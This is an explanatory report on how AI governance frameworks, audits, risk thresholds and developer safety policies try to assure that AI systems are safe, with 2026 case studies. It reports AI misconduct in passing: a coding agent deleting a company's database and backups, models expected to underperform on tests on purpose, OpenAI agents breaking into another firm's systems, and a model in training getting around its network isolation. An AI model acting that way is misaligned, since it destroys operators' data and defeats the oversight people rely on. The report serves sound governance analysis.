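# How AI governance frameworks try to give confidence that AI systems are safe

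## What assurance is and what can be assured

AI assurance means giving people good grounds to believe a claim about an AI system or the company behind it, usually that the system is safe enough for some use. Governments want these grounds before they allow a system, businesses before they buy it and insurers before they cover it. The developer (the company that trains the underlying model) knows the most about the system but also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. Laws, company policies, technical standards and independent checks all try to address this conflict of interest. They matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, whose abilities could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

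ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from three international standards bodies, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Under this definition, people can assure a specific claim about a model, but not the model in general. The confidence must also be justified, so persuading people that the claim is true is not enough.

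### Claim, argument and evidence

The standard requires a claim to be a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property and specifies the conditions, the period for which it holds and a limit on the uncertainty. "Our AI is safe" does not qualify because it has no clearly defined property, conditions, period or limit on uncertainty. A hypothetical claim that would qualify is "With the filters on, and until the developer next changes the model, fewer than one in 10,000 requests for working attack code succeed, and we hold this with 95% confidence." The property here is the success rate. The claim no longer applies if someone switches off the filters or updates the model.

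Evidence is the data that bears on the claim, such as test results or inspection records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, illustrates the idea with the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars. One certificate he shows is for a car that passed on 14 April 2026, and it expires on 25 April 2027. The claim is roughly that the car is fit for the road, and the evidence is what the inspector found that day. The certificate doesn't state the argument, but it would be something like this: the inspector checked the parts whose failure causes accidents and knew how to judge them, and those parts wear slowly enough for a yearly check to suffice. The certificate also lists a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp, but the car still passed because somebody had decided which faults are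 tolerable.

The argument is the easiest part to overlook. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, includes a sample claim that a system is "sufficiently robust". The supporting argument is that the system's training included examples altered to imitate harsh conditions, and the evidence is documentation of that training. The documentation could be flawless and the claim still false, because a model can train on such examples without learning to cope with them. ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid if the truth of its premises guarantees its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. To be valid, the robustness argument also needs the premise that this kind of training produces enough robustness, and that premise needs its own evidence. A safety case, the structured document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough,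 is meant largely to expose such missing premises.

### Being safe, having evidence and being trusted

A car with excellent brakes is safe even if no inspector has seen it, but its owner has no evidence that it is safe. Many modest AI tools are probably also safe without evidence to show it.

A system can be unsafe despite evidence that it is safe. A car might pass an inspection and lose its brake fluid two days later. A less obvious failure occurs when the evidence is good but supports a different, closely related claim. Suppose a developer shows that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in English, then releases it to people who write in forty languages. Even if the tests are impeccable, they don't show whether the chatbot refuses such requests in the other languages.

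People's trust in assurance doesn't always match its quality. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the public cares as much about which organisation provides assurance as about how it does so. Relying on the organisation's identity is a sensible shortcut only when the organisation is competent and independent. People can also doubt assurance that is well founded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company's statements about its own systems can draw on deep inside knowledge and still lack the credibility of a statement free of conflicts of interest. A developer might therefore do excellent safety testing without making outsiders any more confident.

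Brundage and colleagues want well-calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the evidence. By that standard, a scheme that raises trust without adding evidence does harm, because it leads people to rely on a system more than they should.

### The model, the system and the organisation

Assurance can apply to a model, a system or an organisation, and assurance of one doesn't carry over to the others. A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers. A system is the model together with the software around it, including standing instructions, filters, the tools it can operate and limits on who may use it. The organisation is the company that builds and runs the model and system, including its security, staff and way of making decisions.

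Stroud relays an incident that illustrates this. In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, reported that an AI coding agent (a model with the tools to act on its own) had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call to another program. When asked to explain, the agent accurately listed the safety rules it had just broken. A test of the model alone might well have shown that it could state those rules, but this would have been no help in preventing the deletion. The important facts were about the system, which let the agent delete the backups without anyone else's approval. A post-mortem that Stroud quotes places responsibility on the people and vendors who granted that authority, which is an organisational matter. The account is Crane's own and he blames his vendors, so the question of fault deserves some caution, but the technical lesson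 doesn't depend on who was at fault.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which someone draws a conclusion about the whole from a test of one part. In their analysis, risk arises from software, computing hardware and governance together, and a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. Theft is the clearest example, because a product's filters do not restrict a stolen copy of the model. A claim about the product therefore does not cover what a thief could do. Conversely, a system may be safe enough even if its model has dangerous abilities, as long as the filters work and the company prevents theft. Testing the model cannot show that the company will prevent theft, because that is a claim about the organisation.

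### Process and outcome

Assurance can be about process, meaning that the developer ran the required tests, kept records and had a responsible person sign off, or about outcome, meaning that harm is unlikely. Process is easier to check because records exist, but people care about outcomes. Using evidence about process to judge outcomes relies on the assumption that good steps produce good systems.

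*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside assessors to judge both process and outcomes. The assessors interview the people involved to judge the process, and examine data, models and experimental results to judge the outcome. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They take it as a widely accepted premise that better process causes better outcomes, and the method does not try to show this. They add that rigorous proof would need long-running studies across many fields. Unlike this report, they follow accountants in using "audit" only for checks on outcomes and "assurance" for checks on outcomes and process together.

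That admission applies to far more than one method. Evidence that a team followed a good process is decent evidence that it wasn't careless, but weak evidence about whether a new model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, because a careful team can follow every step and still miss it.

Stroud uses material from the operator EDF Energy to describe how nuclear engineering justifies complex technology such as software. The justification has two parts. First, the manufacturer's work must meet recognised good practice, with extra measures wherever it falls short. Second, people independent of the manufacturer test and analyse the product itself, because even an adequate process leaves uncertainty. A technique that counts towards one part cannot count towards the other, since the second part could otherwise repeat the first and add no new evidence.

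### Who checks, and what the check produces

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for checks against requirements, classifies checkers by their relation to the thing they check. A first party provides it. A second party, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting to protect consumers, has a user's interest in it. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in it.

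In hard cases, whether an assessor counts as a first party depends on who controls the work. An outside consultant who carries out an internal audit on a developer's behalf and under its control is still a first party. Kim and colleagues use a looser test, under which anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system is a third party, so a colleague from another department might qualify. Readers therefore can't tell from a press release announcing third-party testing who controlled the testers.

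Each kind of checker has a characteristic weakness. Developers have full access to their systems but also have a stake in the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, maintains that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety processes but not replace them. This is reasonable up to a point, since developers have the most access. Customers know how they use the product and can refuse to pay for it, but they can rarely look inside the model. techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, reports that investors now require assurance evidence and that insurers are considering it when deciding on cover. Independent assessors have the credibility the others lack but often struggle to get information. The UK government found that companies withhold it for reasons that include commercial confidentiality and fear of weakening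 their own security.

Four words for the check itself are easy to confuse:

- An evaluation measures or describes something, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. It needs no pass mark.
- An audit compares what the auditor finds with requirements fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of frontier developers that rest on deep access to non-public information, and they grade the resulting confidence on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.
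- Certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements are met. When the provider makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Neither is a legal guarantee in itself.
- A licence is permission from a public authority, without which the activity is unlawful. The authority might demand an audit or a certificate first, or it might demand very little.

Auditing and certification both require a standard to check against. The UK government acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, and it remains unclear what standards AI systems and their assurers should have to meet. Where no outside standard exists, an auditor can still check whether a developer keeps the promises it wrote for itself.

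The law can also require a check on a product but leave open who performs it. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems for high-risk uses to go through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements, before they reach the market. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists underwriting loans and deciding who is eligible for social benefits among these uses. The Act lets many providers carry out the assessment themselves.

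### Why AI is harder to assure than a bridge or an engine

ISO/IEC/IEEE divide assurance into checking that the specification meets real needs and checking that the finished system meets the specification. For a bridge, engineers can do the second check largely by calculation and inspection, because they choose the steel, know the load and can compare each weld with a drawing. A language model has no such drawing, because its abilities emerge during training without anyone having listed them beforehand. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then adjust it with further training. They can write down how the model ought to behave, but such a document states aims in ordinary language, and engineers cannot reliably trace a sentence of it to a part of the network.

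Open-ended use also makes assurance difficult, because a claim needs stated conditions and people use the same general-purpose model to draft letters, write software and ask about their symptoms. Brundage and colleagues contrast this spread across many critical sectors with earlier technologies, which stayed within more specific domains. An assessor can narrow the claim until the evidence supports it, but the claim then covers less of what people do with the model.

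The faster a system changes, the sooner an assessor's findings go out of date. A yearly car test makes sense because brakes wear slowly. But AI developers constantly alter their models and the surrounding software, and users change their habits, so a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The standard vocabulary from ISO/IEC/IEEE also leaves out the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, which is how most people use frontier models.

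Unlike a bridge, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues expect that as AI systems grow more capable, they will become more likely to perform strategically below their real ability. Someone has to write the software that lets an engine recognise an emissions test, but a model might develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would then be ambiguous, since a harmless model and a dangerous one that underperforms could get the same score.

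AI is easier to assure than a bridge in one respect, because a developer can copy a model exactly and run a test on it many thousands of times. Repeated testing helps much with common failures, less with rare ones, and hardly at all if the model behaves differently whenever it is being tested.

### The main kinds of regime

| Kind of regime | How it works | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | The developer names dangers, tests for them and commits to safeguards | In use, largely voluntary |
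| Outside testing by agreement | Government institutes or private assessors test a model with the developer's consent | In use |
| Frontier AI auditing | Independent auditors with inside access check claims and practices | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues; early forms exist |
| Voluntary certification | A certifier attests that a product or process meets a published standard | Available, though standards are immature |
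| Customer and insurer demands | Buyers and insurers ask for evidence before they commit | Emerging |
| Conformity assessment | Providers show that high-risk systems meet legal requirements before sale | Adopted in the EU, with duties phased in |
| Duties on frontier developers | Laws require safety policies, disclosure or incident reports | Enacted in some jurisdictions |
| Licensing | A developer needs official permission to train or release a model | Proposed for frontier models |

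## How much risk a framework accepts

Suppose a developer has shown that fewer than one in 10,000 requests for working attack code get past its filters. If people send a million such requests a year, almost 100 could still succeed. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable, because more testing won't settle it. The rule they apply is called an acceptance criterion. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford University, argues that defining an "unacceptable" level of risk forces people to decide how much they will accept.

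A company that never defines a criterion for acceptable risk still decides how much risk to accept each time it releases a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon using instructions from its system. Risk here combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, so a criterion has to address both.

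### The main kinds of criterion

The most direct criterion is a numerical limit on the probability of a given harm over a given period, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. For example, a framework might prohibit any model from adding more than one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. Such a limit makes the accepted risk explicit, but applying it requires estimating the probability.

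"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from a British workplace safety law of 1974. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. A developer that has met a fixed safety standard must therefore still add a cheap safeguard if it would help. Critics find the rule vague and blame it for excessive caution. It also leaves a gap for AI, because if nobody knows an affordable way to make a dangerous model safer, its risk already counts as ALARP, however high it is. Many industries pair ALARP with a maximum level of risk that can't be exceeded, whatever it costs to stay below it.

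Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what exists without it. It suits harms like cybercrime, which were common long before chatbots. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Choosing the baseline is harder. If each company compares its new model with those its competitors already sell, every release can look harmless while total risk rises. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points add one percentage point in total. Companies might even behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to. A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons.

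A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen, rather than by the level of risk. Developers prefer these thresholds because they can test for a capability far more easily than they can estimate a risk. But the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. The computing power used in training is an even rougher proxy for risk, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need further assessment.

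### Limits in other industries

Regulators elsewhere have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues report these examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
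| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, convert the aviation limit into one catastrophic failure per 114,155 aircraft-years.

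The British and Swiss rows differ by a factor of 100,000 in the acceptable level for 1,000 deaths, though they also cover different activities. Engineering alone can't explain that gap. Most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, and some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Few worked out the costs and benefits systematically, though shipping regulators did.

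Aviation engineers can work with such a tiny number because they can calculate it instead of observing it directly. They list the ways each part can fail, look up how often each failure has happened in service and combine the rates. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 flight-hours, and nothing can disable both together, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The calculation works only if the engineers know the important failure modes and the parts on the next aircraft resemble those in the records.

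AI developers have few past incidents from which to estimate risk, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail, according to Koessler and colleagues. Last year's failure rate may also be a poor guide to this year's, because designs change quickly and attackers look for ways around filters. Nuclear power has gaps in its records too, and Murray and colleagues note that analysts commonly use structured expert judgement to fill them. A numerical limit can therefore work without complete failure data, though nuclear experts are at least judging physical processes they understand fairly well.

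### Where AI regimes set the bar

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Each company that signs must describe and justify its criteria, including risk tiers, which are levels of danger that require progressively stronger safeguards. If the company finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

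The tiers also need safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A margin allows for error in the assessment. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as over a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule that out.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but argues that fixing it beforehand stops them from adjusting it as a release approaches. This protection is only partial, because the Code lets a developer update its framework if it keeps the framework state of the art and records how and why it changed. A company might still loosen a criterion, but it could not do so in secret, since the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

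American state laws define the harm more precisely. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

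- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Illinois uses the same figures, and a legal summary on Mondaq reports that California does too.

These definitions specify how bad a catastrophe must be, but not how likely it must be. "Material" presumably excludes remote possibilities, but New York's law gives no figure, and developers set their own thresholds for deciding which models could pose such a risk. The single-incident rule also leaves out harm that accumulates. A thousand cyberattacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but none of them would qualify.

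New York's definition also includes a version of the marginal-risk test. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore exclude a risk by citing a textbook with the same information, but not by citing a competitor's chatbot, which prevents the ratchet described above for this kind of risk.

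The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Read literally, this test would let a model with enormous expected benefits carry an enormous risk, even if the people at risk gained little. The bill gives no number and no method for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a chance of mass death. Independent verification organisations would do much of that work, proposing their own metrics when they apply for a government licence, so two of them could weigh the same model differently. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee.

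### The total across developers

Even a clear limit for each developer doesn't cap the overall risk, which also depends on how many developers there are. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the most their limit allows, and their risks are independent. The chance that all ten get through a year without one is 0.9999^10, or about 0.999, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, it is about 1%.

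Independence is a questionable assumption because developers use similar methods and could share a flaw. At the extreme, if they all fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of any catastrophe falls to 1 in 10,000, but ten catastrophes would happen at once. The expected number is the same as if the failures were independent. Harm that arises only when several companies' systems interact could add to this risk if no developer counts it as its own.

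What the limit applies to matters just as much. If it applies to each model, and every developer runs five models with independent risks, the yearly chance rises to about 1 in 200 and the ten-year chance to about 5%. Separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons would add up in the same way. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators dealt with this for rocket launches. The regulators had set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, roughly the same total.

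A regulator could also start from the total risk and divide it among developers. If a government would tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 from the whole industry, ten developers would get about 1 in 100,000 each, and an eleventh would shrink every share. Neither the EU Code nor the FRONTIER Act gives anyone this job. Under the Code, each developer judges the risks from its own models, and under the bill, each model's benefits would be weighed against that model's risk. A company can't set the total alone, since it doesn't control how many competitors it has. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but a national regulator would struggle with a total that includes foreign developers.

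### The dispute over numerical limits

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable afterwards. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a numerical limit in advance makes this harder. Numbers also let people compare dangers. Without them, a company might unknowingly set its cyber threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biological one.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI have developed a way to produce the estimates. They choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first do this for attackers with little or no AI, then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers used a model with given benchmark scores.

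In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $300 million, so the model adds $200 million a year.

The experts give ranges instead of single figures. A computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and calculates the damage each time, which produces a spread of possible outcomes. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the approach to cyberattacks.

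Sceptics object that such estimates are too uncertain to decide anything. Suppose each of the four figures in the invented case could be three times too high or too low. If all four are off by that much in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a comparable range would still span about a factor of nine either way, from roughly $33 million to $2.7 billion. Even this range holds only if the analysts thought of the right scenarios. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds but regard the difficulty of estimation as the key argument against them. They add that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the low estimates they want, with a "veneer of plausibility". One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that none controls the final figure.

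Murray and colleagues believe their use of ranges and simulation allows high confidence in the overall result, which seems too strong. The simulation correctly carries the experts' uncertainty through the arithmetic, but it can't show whether the experts were right. The researchers describe the method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks, but also acknowledge that data on harm from AI is too scarce for easy empirical validation. Applying the method shows that people can carry it out, but doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate. Still, a numerical forecast can be visibly wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, they know they have something to fix.

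Defenders of numerical risk limits also reply that capability thresholds involve the same judgement about acceptable risk, but leave it implicit. If a company will release any model that can't guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it has implicitly judged the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement depends on assumptions, written down or not, about how many people would try and how far weaker help would get them. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting these thresholds seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was.

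A framework that leaves out the number still makes a judgement about acceptable risk, but that doesn't make the number any more reliable. Capability thresholds are more practical because an outsider can repeat a test more easily than check a guess about terrorists' intentions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve.

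An uncertain risk estimate can still be enough for a decision, depending on where the limit lies. A range of $33 million to $2.7 billion is clearly below a limit of $10 billion and clearly above one of $10 million. If the limit is inside the range, such as $1 billion, the estimate doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. The framework then needs a rule on whether the developer must show that the risk is below the limit or someone else must show that it is above.

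## Developers' own safety frameworks

For most frontier models, the developer uses its own published safety framework to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evidence shows that a model is within that limit. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

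Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three follow roughly the same cycle. The company identifies a danger, sets a capability threshold for it, tests its models, applies safeguards to any model that crosses the threshold and decides whether to proceed. It then publishes some information about the decision and occasionally revises the framework.

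### From naming a danger to rewriting the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that would enable it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

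A drawback of the measurability criterion is that dangers nobody can test for yet get less protection. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

Other companies' frameworks cover different risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes harmful manipulation, though it labels that threshold exploratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none specifically about cyberattacks, so a model wouldn't cross any of them through extraordinary hacking ability alone.

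OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented danger. In cybersecurity, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" for severe harm, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, describes the tracked levels as a way to act before a risk becomes critical.

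Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worry about AI that automates AI research, because new dangers could then appear faster than anyone could assess them, but they define this threshold differently. Google DeepMind's top threshold is a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a pace of progress, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is either a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation.

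Doubling the pace of progress is harder than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency in using it, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model hasn't crossed the threshold if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much, because the overall pace stays constant.

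OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, weighs the scores against everything else it knows and can order a deeper study. Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn it that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing.

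When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm, pick safeguards for each and decide how well each safeguard must work. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't say how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because two careful reviewers could both understand the rule correctly, look at the same record of attempts to get past the safeguards, and still disagree about whether the risk was sufficiently low.

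People who also run the business make the final decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes it on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that competitors already create, the board and the trust must approve it. Google DeepMind's section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but doesn't identify a decision-maker.

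Developers also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasoning for major releases, with redactions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

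Each company also controls changes to its own framework. OpenAI's leadership approves changes after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a log of changes. Google DeepMind's "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to its framework.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
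|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; evading human oversight |
| Safeguards | A company plan for each threshold, plus more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | Chosen case by case, with a recommended level of security against theft for each critical level |
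| Conditions for stopping | Delay only for models that can automate AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all such competitors have strong safeguards | No release at High until safeguards suffice; at Critical, halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | No public release until the company finds the remaining risk acceptable; no further development without security it considers adequate |
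| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research, or if the trust asks; yearly check of procedure | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available | "Where required or appropriate" |

The yearly check at Anthropic covers whether the company followed its main procedures, and explicitly not whether its judgements about risk were correct.

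### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest cyber rule for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated its earlier models High at most.

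At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, and its detailed examples of safeguards are all for the High level. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that fell short of new, stricter security requirements. It let the rest continue, with automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning and could trigger an interruption.

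Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads "cannot rule out". The framework requires extra safeguards for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, so tightening security was probably compulsory. The halt applies once a model has the Critical capability, and OpenAI decides whether a model has it. To end the halt, OpenAI only has to specify adequate safeguards. A separate rule requires the safeguards to minimise the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI judges that as well.

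On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was preparing another version of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold and to an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company stops the process that triggered it. Neither the pause nor the 30-minute rule comes from version 2, so OpenAI was improvising much of its response.

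OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical cyber model on 1 September and planned to give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework lists restricting access to trusted users as one way to prevent misuse, along with making the model refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its use. The framework required adequate safeguards before release but left OpenAI to choose them and judge whether they were adequate.

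In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, though it did not promise to. It seems not to have done so. Four weeks after the designation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but the company was still working on a framework to codify this. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November announces a new Preparedness Framework.

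By then OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision as an example of holding a model back when the company needs "more time to meet our safety standards". The framework would have forbidden the release if OpenAI had found the safeguards insufficient, but outsiders can't tell from that explanation whether a rule compelled the decision or the leadership chose to be careful.

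OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network isolation on 20 September and gained limited internet access. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported this in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

These decisions are evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety without a regulator ordering it to, but weaker evidence that the framework caused the restraint. Someone who had read only version 2 in July would have expected a halt at the Critical level, but not an 11-day stop over a network fault or a shelved successor. If the company's restraint depends on its leaders' judgement at the time, outsiders can learn little from the framework about what those leaders will do next time.

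### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A developer writes and interprets its own framework, and can change it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This commitment didn't depend on what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which contains no such unconditional commitment.

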